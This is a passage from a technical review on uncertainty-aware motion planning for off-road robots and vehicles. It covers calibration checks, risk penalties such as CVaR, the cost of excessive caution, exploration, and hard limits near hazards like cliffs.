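The extra viewpoints also reduced operator interventions on the four new staircases from eight to one. The planner in that test tracked the predicted waypoints and ignored the ellipses, so the gain came from better waypoints. Dong and colleagues then built a planner that follows confident waypoints closely and allows more distance from uncertain ones, but they compared it with simpler planners only through examples. In one example, a network trained without the extra viewpoints assigned high confidence to wrong waypoints, and the robot ran into a handrail. Isotonic regression cannot fix such a case because it preserves the order of the original uncertainty estimates.

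Average coverage can also hide local failures. If 80 per cent of the predictions are for straight flights of stairs and 20 per cent are for landings, the ellipses can contain 99 per cent of the waypoints on the flights and only 54 per cent on the landings, and overall coverage will still be 90 per cent. The landings, where the robot has to turn, are more dangerous.

The effect of wrongly scaled uncertainty depends on the planner. Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues measured this effect in simulated city driving in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026). Two related networks, Trajectron++ and HAICU, predicted where other road users would go. The planner kept the car out of a region around each prediction, and the prediction's covariance set the size of that region. Shah and colleagues multiplied all covariances by factors from a quarter to five.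 A factor of a third narrows the spread to about 58 per cent of its original width.

With HAICU, the best overall driving score was 0.77, at a factor of one third. The score was 0.73 with the original covariances and 0.64 at a factor of five. This suggests that the spread of HAICU's predictions was too wide, although the difference between 0.77 and 0.73 is about the size of the statistical uncertainty. At a factor of a quarter, the car made more progress, but its average time to collision at constant speed fell from 3.2 to 2.3 seconds.

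Shah and colleagues consider HAICU the better-calibrated network and find no clear trend when they scale the covariances of Trajectron++. The driving score with Trajectron++ tends to fall as the covariances grow, from 0.58 at the smallest scaling factors to 0.47 at the largest, but progress and time to collision vary erratically. No factor brought the driving score close to HAICU's. This fits the view that scaling the covariances cannot correct predictions that are in the wrong place.

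In the same study, which model looked best depended on the measure. On the test scenarios, the two networks had the same calibration error, 0.13, for predictions eight seconds ahead, but HAICU had the better log-likelihood, which heavily penalizes errors that are large compared with the stated spread. At three seconds, a rule that assumed constant speed and a fixed spread had the lowest calibration error, 0.08, but by far the worst log-likelihood. It was about right on average but occasionally wrong by many times its stated spread, and a planner can exploit that kind of error.

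### Testing the estimate on the planner's own routes

A good result on recorded drives may not hold for the routes a planner picks, because picking the route with the lowest estimated cost can make calibrated estimates overconfident. Suppose a planner compares equally good routes, and its cost estimates have independent, normally distributed errors and perfectly calibrated uncertainties. For any one route, the true cost lies within 1.64 standard deviations of the estimate 90 per cent of the time. For the route with the lowest estimate, the true cost lies within this range only if no estimate is more than 1.64 standard deviations too low. The probability of that is $0.95^5$, or 77 per cent, with five routes and 36 per cent with twenty.

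A builder should therefore compare estimated uncertainty with measured error along routes the planner has chosen. The routes must be at sites absent from both the training data and the recalibration data, and the planner should run with its intended penalty weight and number of candidates. For every stretch, the builder records the predicted motion and its uncertainty, drives the route, and measures the error over the planner's look-ahead distance. Comparing the results with those from routes chosen at random or by a human driver shows how much of any failure comes from the planner's choice of routes.

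Some chosen routes will be too dangerous to drive. The builder can still test a model of the ground's shape by surveying a whole site, hiding part of the survey from the planner and comparing the model's predictions with the hidden part. This doesn't test predictions about friction. A simulator can replay any route, as Pandya did with the block-pushing task, but the result is only as accurate as the simulator.

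The builder should first check whether errors are larger where the model reports more uncertainty. This can be done by sorting the stretches by reported uncertainty, dividing them into five equal groups and computing the average error in each. If the error does not rise from group to group, no penalty weight will make the estimate useful. The comparison should also hold speed roughly constant, because errors and uncertainties both tend to grow with speed. An estimate can therefore correlate strongly with error overall and still fail to distinguish mud from gravel at any given speed. An ensemble adds nothing if speed alone ranks the errors just as well.

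If the ranking holds, the builder can next check, for each kind of terrain, how many errors fall within their stated 90 per cent ranges. With 200 independent stretches, the measured share is accurate to about 4 percentage points. Neighbouring stretches of one route share many of their errors, so 200 stretches from ten routes give the builder much less information than 200 from separate routes.

The builder should also record what happened to the vehicle, including wheel loads near the rollover limit, stuck wheels and operator interventions. An uncertainty estimate that predicts position errors well may still fail to predict these events, as happened with the obstacles in Wang's arena, and the planner then needs a separate penalty for them. Changing a penalty weight or retraining the model sends the vehicle along different routes, so the builder has to repeat the test after either.

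## The cost of avoiding uncertain regions

An uncertainty estimate can pass all these tests and still lead to a worse route, because the ground where the model is uncertain is often good. In the earlier example, where a known route has a cost of 10 and an uncertain one has a true cost of 8, a penalty with κ = 2 lowers the chance that the planner takes the better route from 84 to 16 per cent.

### Missed shortcuts against bad routes

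Whether a penalty is worth this price depends on how often uncertain routes are bad and how much harm a bad one does. Suppose a share $p$ of the uncertain routes truly cost 8 and the others 12, with a standard deviation of 2 for every estimate. Missing a good route loses $G=2$. Taking a bad one loses $L$, which is also 2 if the route merely takes longer, but much more if the vehicle can get stuck there and the model's cost leaves that out. The average loss per trip is

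$$p\,G\,\Phi(\kappa-1)+(1-p)\,L\,\Phi(-\kappa-1)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Raising κ increases the first term and reduces the second. The total is smallest at

$$\kappa^*=\tfrac12\ln\frac{(1-p)\,L}{p\,G}$$

The table gives the average loss when half of the uncertain routes are good.

| Loss from taking a bad route | κ = 0 | κ = 1 | κ = 2 | Best κ |
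|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0 |
| 20 | 1.75 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 1.2 |
| 200 | 16.0 | 2.8 | 0.98 | 2.3 |

If a bad route only wastes as much time as a good one saves, any penalty makes the vehicle slower on average. If nine in ten uncertain routes are good, the best κ is even negative, about −1.1, and the planner should prefer uncertain ground. But setting κ too high can lose at most 1 per trip here, the average value of all the missed shortcuts, while setting it too low can lose 16. A designer who does not know $L$ therefore has reason to err toward a higher κ, as long as a known route exists.

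### Falls and driving speed

Zuo and colleagues' planner draws many complete ground surfaces from the Gaussian process, all consistent with the laser measurements, and computes the terrain cost on each. This gives every spot on the map a range of costs, and the planner uses their mean plus κ standard deviations as its estimate. The team tested κ = 0, 0.842 and 1.645 on a simulated Clearpath Husky. If the costs were normally distributed, the true cost would be below the estimate 50, 80 and 95 per cent of the time, respectively.

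On a mountain, the robot reached its goal in all 40 runs at every setting, and its tilt hardly changed. The laser had covered the nearby ground densely, so the penalty was small and had little effect on the route. The other terrain had a cliff that the robot's sensors detected only in part. The robot made ten runs from each of two starting points a metre apart.

| Successful runs out of 10 | κ = 0 | κ = 0.842 | κ = 1.645 |
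|---|---|---|---|
| First starting point | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Second starting point | 0 | 2 | 9 |

From the second starting point, the difference between two successes and none could easily be due to chance, but the difference between nine and two is unlikely to be. A designer who had tried only the middle setting might have concluded that the penalty does not work. From the first starting point, the penalty made little difference. Most of the improvement there came from averaging over many surfaces, since a planner that computed costs from the single most likely surface succeeded in only two runs.

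Zuo and colleagues report no path lengths or travel times for these runs, so the length of the detours is unknown. However, all the failures in the table were falls, and the robot never ran out of time, even at the most cautious setting.

*TravSUITE* reports speeds for a full-size all-terrain vehicle on a snowy course of about 1.4 kilometres. Its network learns to fill in parts of the map that the sensors have not seen (inpainting) and predicts a range of costs for every cell. The risk term replaces each cell's average cost with its conditional value at risk (CVaR). A safety operator intervened when a collision seemed imminent or the vehicle stopped making progress.

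| Version | Interventions | Of these, for collisions | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inpainting, no risk term | 4 | 1 | 4.33 m/s |
| Inpainting | 2 | 2 | 4.79 m/s |
| Inpainting and risk term | 1 | 0 | 4.49 m/s |
| Inpainting, hand-designed cost formula | 1 | 1 | 5.23 m/s |

*TravSUITE* reports that inpainting and risk estimation together can reduce navigation errors by 80 per cent and increase driving speed by 5 per cent. In the paper's table, however, interventions fall from four to one, a reduction of 75 per cent, and average speed rises by 3.7 per cent. Adding collisions to interventions gives a reduction of 80 per cent but counts every collision twice. The 5 per cent figure matches the rise in top speed, from 6.84 to 7.16 metres per second.

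The whole gain in speed came with inpainting. Adding the risk term then reduced the average speed by 6 per cent, which added about 20 seconds over the course, and there was one fewer intervention. This trade is worth making if an intervention takes longer than 20 seconds, although chance could explain a difference of one intervention. The fastest version had no risk term and also needed only one intervention, so the trial is weak evidence for the risk term in general.

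Caution was clearly useful in one case. The trail had traffic cones on it, and the training data included none. The version with inpainting alone planned a path straight through them. The network's predictions for the cones were uncertain, so adding the risk term raised their cost enough for the vehicle to go around them over the grass.

### How caution can make a vehicle faster

*TravSUITE* attributes the speed gain from inpainting mainly to less braking. When the predicted safe speed for a patch ahead drops briefly, the vehicle must slow down well before reaching it, and a more complete map has fewer of these drops. This benefit comes from reducing the uncertainty instead of steering around it. The version without inpainting also had a smaller network, but in tests on recorded drives with the same network, inpainting still brought the planned paths 21 per cent closer to those of human drivers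 at the main site and 9 per cent closer at another.

A penalty can also save time directly if the uncertain ground is slow. Suppose a robot with a commanded speed of 1 metre per second can cross 20 metres of vegetation or take a 45-metre dirt track. It moves at 90 per cent of the commanded speed on dirt, and at either 90 or 10 per cent in the vegetation, with equal probability. A planner that uses the average for vegetation, 50 per cent, predicts 40 seconds for the vegetation and 50 for the dirt, so it chooses the vegetation. The crossing takes either 22 or 200 seconds, an average of 111. A planner that considers only the worse half of the outcomes chooses the dirt track and saves about a minute on average.

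The results in *EVORA* (2023) fit this explanation. When the planner used the average of the worst 40 per cent of traction values, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR), it reached the goal more reliably and sooner than planners that used the expected traction or assumed no slip. A fixed penalty on all vegetation worked less well. Where vegetation covered 70 per cent of the ground and the success rate was below 90 per cent, the planners that used CVaR offered a better trade-off between success and time. *EVORA* also notes that a faster setting with a lower success rate may be preferable for a time-critical mission.

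A cautious vehicle can drive more slowly and still need less time overall, because failed runs take time too. In *Risk-Aware Off-Road Navigation via a Learned Speed Distribution Map* (2022), raising the risk weight from 0 to 0.6 increased a Clearpath Warthog's success rate from 42 to 72 per cent and lowered its average speed. With the weight at 0, the planner chose shorter paths through vegetation, and on one of them the robot hit bushes and lost track of its position. The reported speeds cover only successful runs. If the robot could try again after each failure, it would need an average of 2.4 attempts with the weight at 0 and 1.4 with it at 0.6. If failed attempts also took as long as successful ones, the cautious setting could take 71 per cent longer per attempt before it became slower overall.

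Avoiding uncertain regions doesn't help where there is little slow or dangerous ground to avoid. Gibson and colleagues compared two risk settings on clear trails, and the more cautious one took longer.

### When no route is left

Too much caution can leave the vehicle without a route. *Opportunities to Parallelize Path Planning Algorithms for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Eichhorn, 2011) describes a planner for gliders that looks for the route with the earliest worst-case arrival. The eastward current, the northward current and the vehicle's speed through the water are uncertain, so the planner simulates each leg with all eight combinations of their highest and lowest values. It records the earliest and latest arrival times and starts the next leg from both.

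The test used a simulated ocean jet modelled on the Gulf Stream. The current along its centre runs at twice the vehicle's speed. Eichhorn assumed errors of 0, 2.5, 5, 10 and 15 per cent in the three quantities. From one starting point, the planner found a route across the jet with assumed errors of up to 5 per cent, but none at 10 or 15. From another, it found a route at every error level, but the routes used the jet less as the assumed error grew.

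A small change in the assumed error can rule out a route because the vehicle must cancel any sideways current to stay on a straight leg. Suppose the sideways current is 0.45 and the vehicle's speed is 0.5. With errors of 5 per cent in both, the worst case is a current of 0.4725 against a speed of 0.475, so the vehicle can just hold its course. With errors of 10 per cent, the worst case is 0.495 against 0.45, and the planner discards the leg, even though the vehicle could cross it if the forecast is right. The method also assumes the worst case on each leg separately, although it is unlikely to occur on all of them.

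One response is to reduce caution only as far as necessary. The planner in *STEP* (2023), which a team used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics contest, scores routes by conditional value at risk (CVaR), with a parameter α that sets how cautious the score is. If the robot is trapped or no route is acceptable at the current α, the planner gradually lowers α until one is. It also sets α by each robot's role in the mission, so robots working together can take different levels of risk.

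*TravSUITE* uses a simpler rule. It makes the cost slightly more cautious whenever the vehicle drives above one set speed, and slightly less cautious whenever it drives below another. This can free a vehicle that has stopped in front of harmless bushes. But a vehicle may also be slow because it is creeping along the edge of a ditch, where lowering its caution is dangerous. A fixed lower limit on caution would reduce this danger.

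The planner in Schmittle's *Off-Road Navigation Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2025) applies full caution only to the next stretch of the route. It draws 100 possible maps from what the sensors have reported, finds the best path on each, and scores every path on 10,000 possible maps. In most of the tests, a possible collision on the next stretch counts 10 or 20 times as much as one farther on. Obstacles detected at a distance are often false alarms, and the vehicle can look again when it gets closer. Schmittle found that weighting all possible collisions equally could make the planner too cautious.

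Schmittle tested the planner in simulation on 134 maps recorded by a full-size off-road vehicle. With the noisiest sensor readings, it had a lower total cost of travel time and collisions than two other planners that sample maps. With little noise, the three performed about equally well. The planner ignores the worst quarter of each path's costs, whereas CVaR averages only the worst costs. A path with a 10 per cent chance of a collision can therefore get the same score as one with no such chance. That may be acceptable where a collision would cause only minor damage, but not where the vehicle could fall into a quarry.

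### Avoided ground stays uncertain

Avoidance also limits what the vehicle can learn. The vehicle measures the error when it drives onto ground that the planner wrongly trusts. But if the planner wrongly avoids a stretch of ground, the vehicle collects no data there, so the mistaken estimate can last indefinitely.

Trying an uncertain route can be worthwhile even if its expected cost is higher than the known route's. Suppose the known route costs 10 and the model predicts a cost of 11 for the uncertain route, with a standard deviation of 2. A trial then costs 1 more than the known route on average. If it reveals the true cost, the vehicle will use the new route only if it costs less than 10, which saves an average of 0.4 on every later trip. These savings exceed the extra cost of the trial after three more trips. But if the trial also carries a 1 per cent chance of a loss of 1,000, its average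 cost rises by 10, and the vehicle needs 28 more trips to recover it. Exploration can therefore benefit a delivery robot that drives the same way every day, but not a rover that passes once.

Deliberate exploration before deployment moves such trials to a time and place of the engineers' choosing. Seo, Mun and Kim (2023), in *Safe Navigation in Unstructured Environments by Minimizing Uncertainty in Control and Perception*, train an ensemble to predict the vehicle's motion. While collecting data, the vehicle chooses its commands to minimize

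$$q(x_t)+\tfrac12\,u_t^{\mathsf T}R\,u_t-w_D\,D(x_t,u_t)$$

where $q$ is the cost of the task, the middle term is the cost of effort, $D$ is the disagreement within the ensemble and $w_D$ is a positive weight. The minus sign makes disagreement attractive, so the vehicle tries the speeds and steering commands about which the models disagree. As data come in, the models grow more alike and the attraction fades. *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics (2023)* uses the same ensemble for both phases. In deployment, disagreement becomes a penalty, and the vehicle avoids what it sought out before.

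This works best for the vehicle's own motion, because engineers can let the vehicle skid on an open field. It is much harder for terrain. Seo and colleagues train a classifier to recognize ground that resembles what the vehicle has already driven on, and the planner avoids the rest because the vehicle may be unable to cross it. The planner therefore also avoids harmless kinds of ground that the vehicle has never crossed.

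The alternative is to learn from every traverse after deployment. Bricarello and colleagues' four-legged robot measures the slip, forces and energy use of its steps and retrains its terrain model in the background. Such retraining can make the model less accurate on earlier terrain, so the program mixes new foot contacts with up to 150 stored ones. It also tests each new version on held-out contacts and adopts it only if the predictions improve on recent contacts and get no more than 0.15 per cent worse on old ones.

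Bricarello and colleagues started with a model trained only on a laboratory floor and updated it with 951 contacts on artificial grass, textured foam and plain foam. When the program used old contacts to accept or reject updates, the model's score on those contacts worsened by 0.61 per cent, compared with 0.79 per cent without this test, a reduction of 23 per cent. This comparison favours the method because the same contacts were used to select the updates. In a separate evaluation on the floor, the error rose by 0.80 per cent with the test and 0.92 per cent without it. In both cases, the error on each new surface fell by an average of only about 1.7 per cent.

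The experiment also does not show whether the planner would have sent the robot onto foam, because the contacts came from one recording with a fixed order of surfaces. The robot's map subtracts only 0.15 standard deviations from each predicted score, so the robot can still cross somewhat unfamiliar ground and gather data there. A larger penalty would slow its learning about that ground. Bricarello and colleagues list deliberate sampling of unfamiliar terrain as future work.

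Learning from experience also requires mistakes that the vehicle can survive, so a vehicle cannot learn about cliffs this way. On a simulated course, Seo and colleagues' vehicle drove over three unfamiliar kinds of bump, updated its terrain model, and avoided the difficult ones from then on. Without the updates, it kept hitting the bumps and rolled over.

### A penalty or a hard limit

The choice of κ depends most on whether the vehicle can recover from a bad route, because that determines the loss. If the worst outcome is a delay, a small κ or none is enough, and the vehicle learns faster. If the vehicle can get stuck but not wrecked, the earlier formula suggests a κ of 1 to 2 for losses of roughly 10 to 100 times the value of a shortcut.

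The formula is a poor guide when the loss is irreversible. Even for a loss a million times the value of a shortcut, it gives a κ of only about 7, and that assumes errors follow the bell curve far beyond any available data. A large enough saving can also outweigh a penalty. In Zuo and colleagues' planner, for example, the cost of a spot cannot exceed 2 before the penalty, even at a cliff edge. Near cliffs, deep water and steep side slopes, a designer should therefore bar the planner from ground that the sensors have not seen, or keep plans inside a trusted domain where one is available. The planner can still use a penalty to rank the remaining routes.

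How much the planner loses by taking or avoiding an uncertain route depends on the length of the detour. With κ = 1.645 and a standard deviation of 2, the predicted saving has to exceed 3.3 before the planner takes the uncertain route. If the safe detour adds only 1 to the path cost, the planner takes the detour and loses little at most. If the detour adds 40, the same penalty is too small to matter, and the planner takes the uncertain route. That is reasonable on muddy fields, where the vehicle would probably just lose some time, but dangerous beside a ravine, which again calls for a hard limit.

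A person who can step in reduces the loss from a bad route. *TravSUITE*'s operator drove the vehicle past each obstacle and then handed control back, so a wrong choice caused little loss, and a low κ would have been defensible. But the person must be able to act in time. The operators of an underwater glider can reach it only when it surfaces, hours after it has entered a bad current, so the planner gets effectively no help from them.

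Human help also makes a hard limit more practical. When the limit leaves no route, the vehicle can stop and ask someone to check the camera images and permit a crossing. Without human help, it needs another fallback, such as viewing the ground from a different side or waiting for a better forecast. Relaxing the limit automatically, as *STEP* lowers α, is suitable only for hazards the vehicle would survive.

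Within these bounds, a designer still has to find κ by trial, running the planner at several values on the intended kind of terrain and recording failures and travel time. The travel time should include failed runs, because averaging only the successful ones makes a risky setting look faster than it is. The trials should also cover places where the sensors miss a serious hazard. All three values of κ looked equally good on Zuo and colleagues' mountain.
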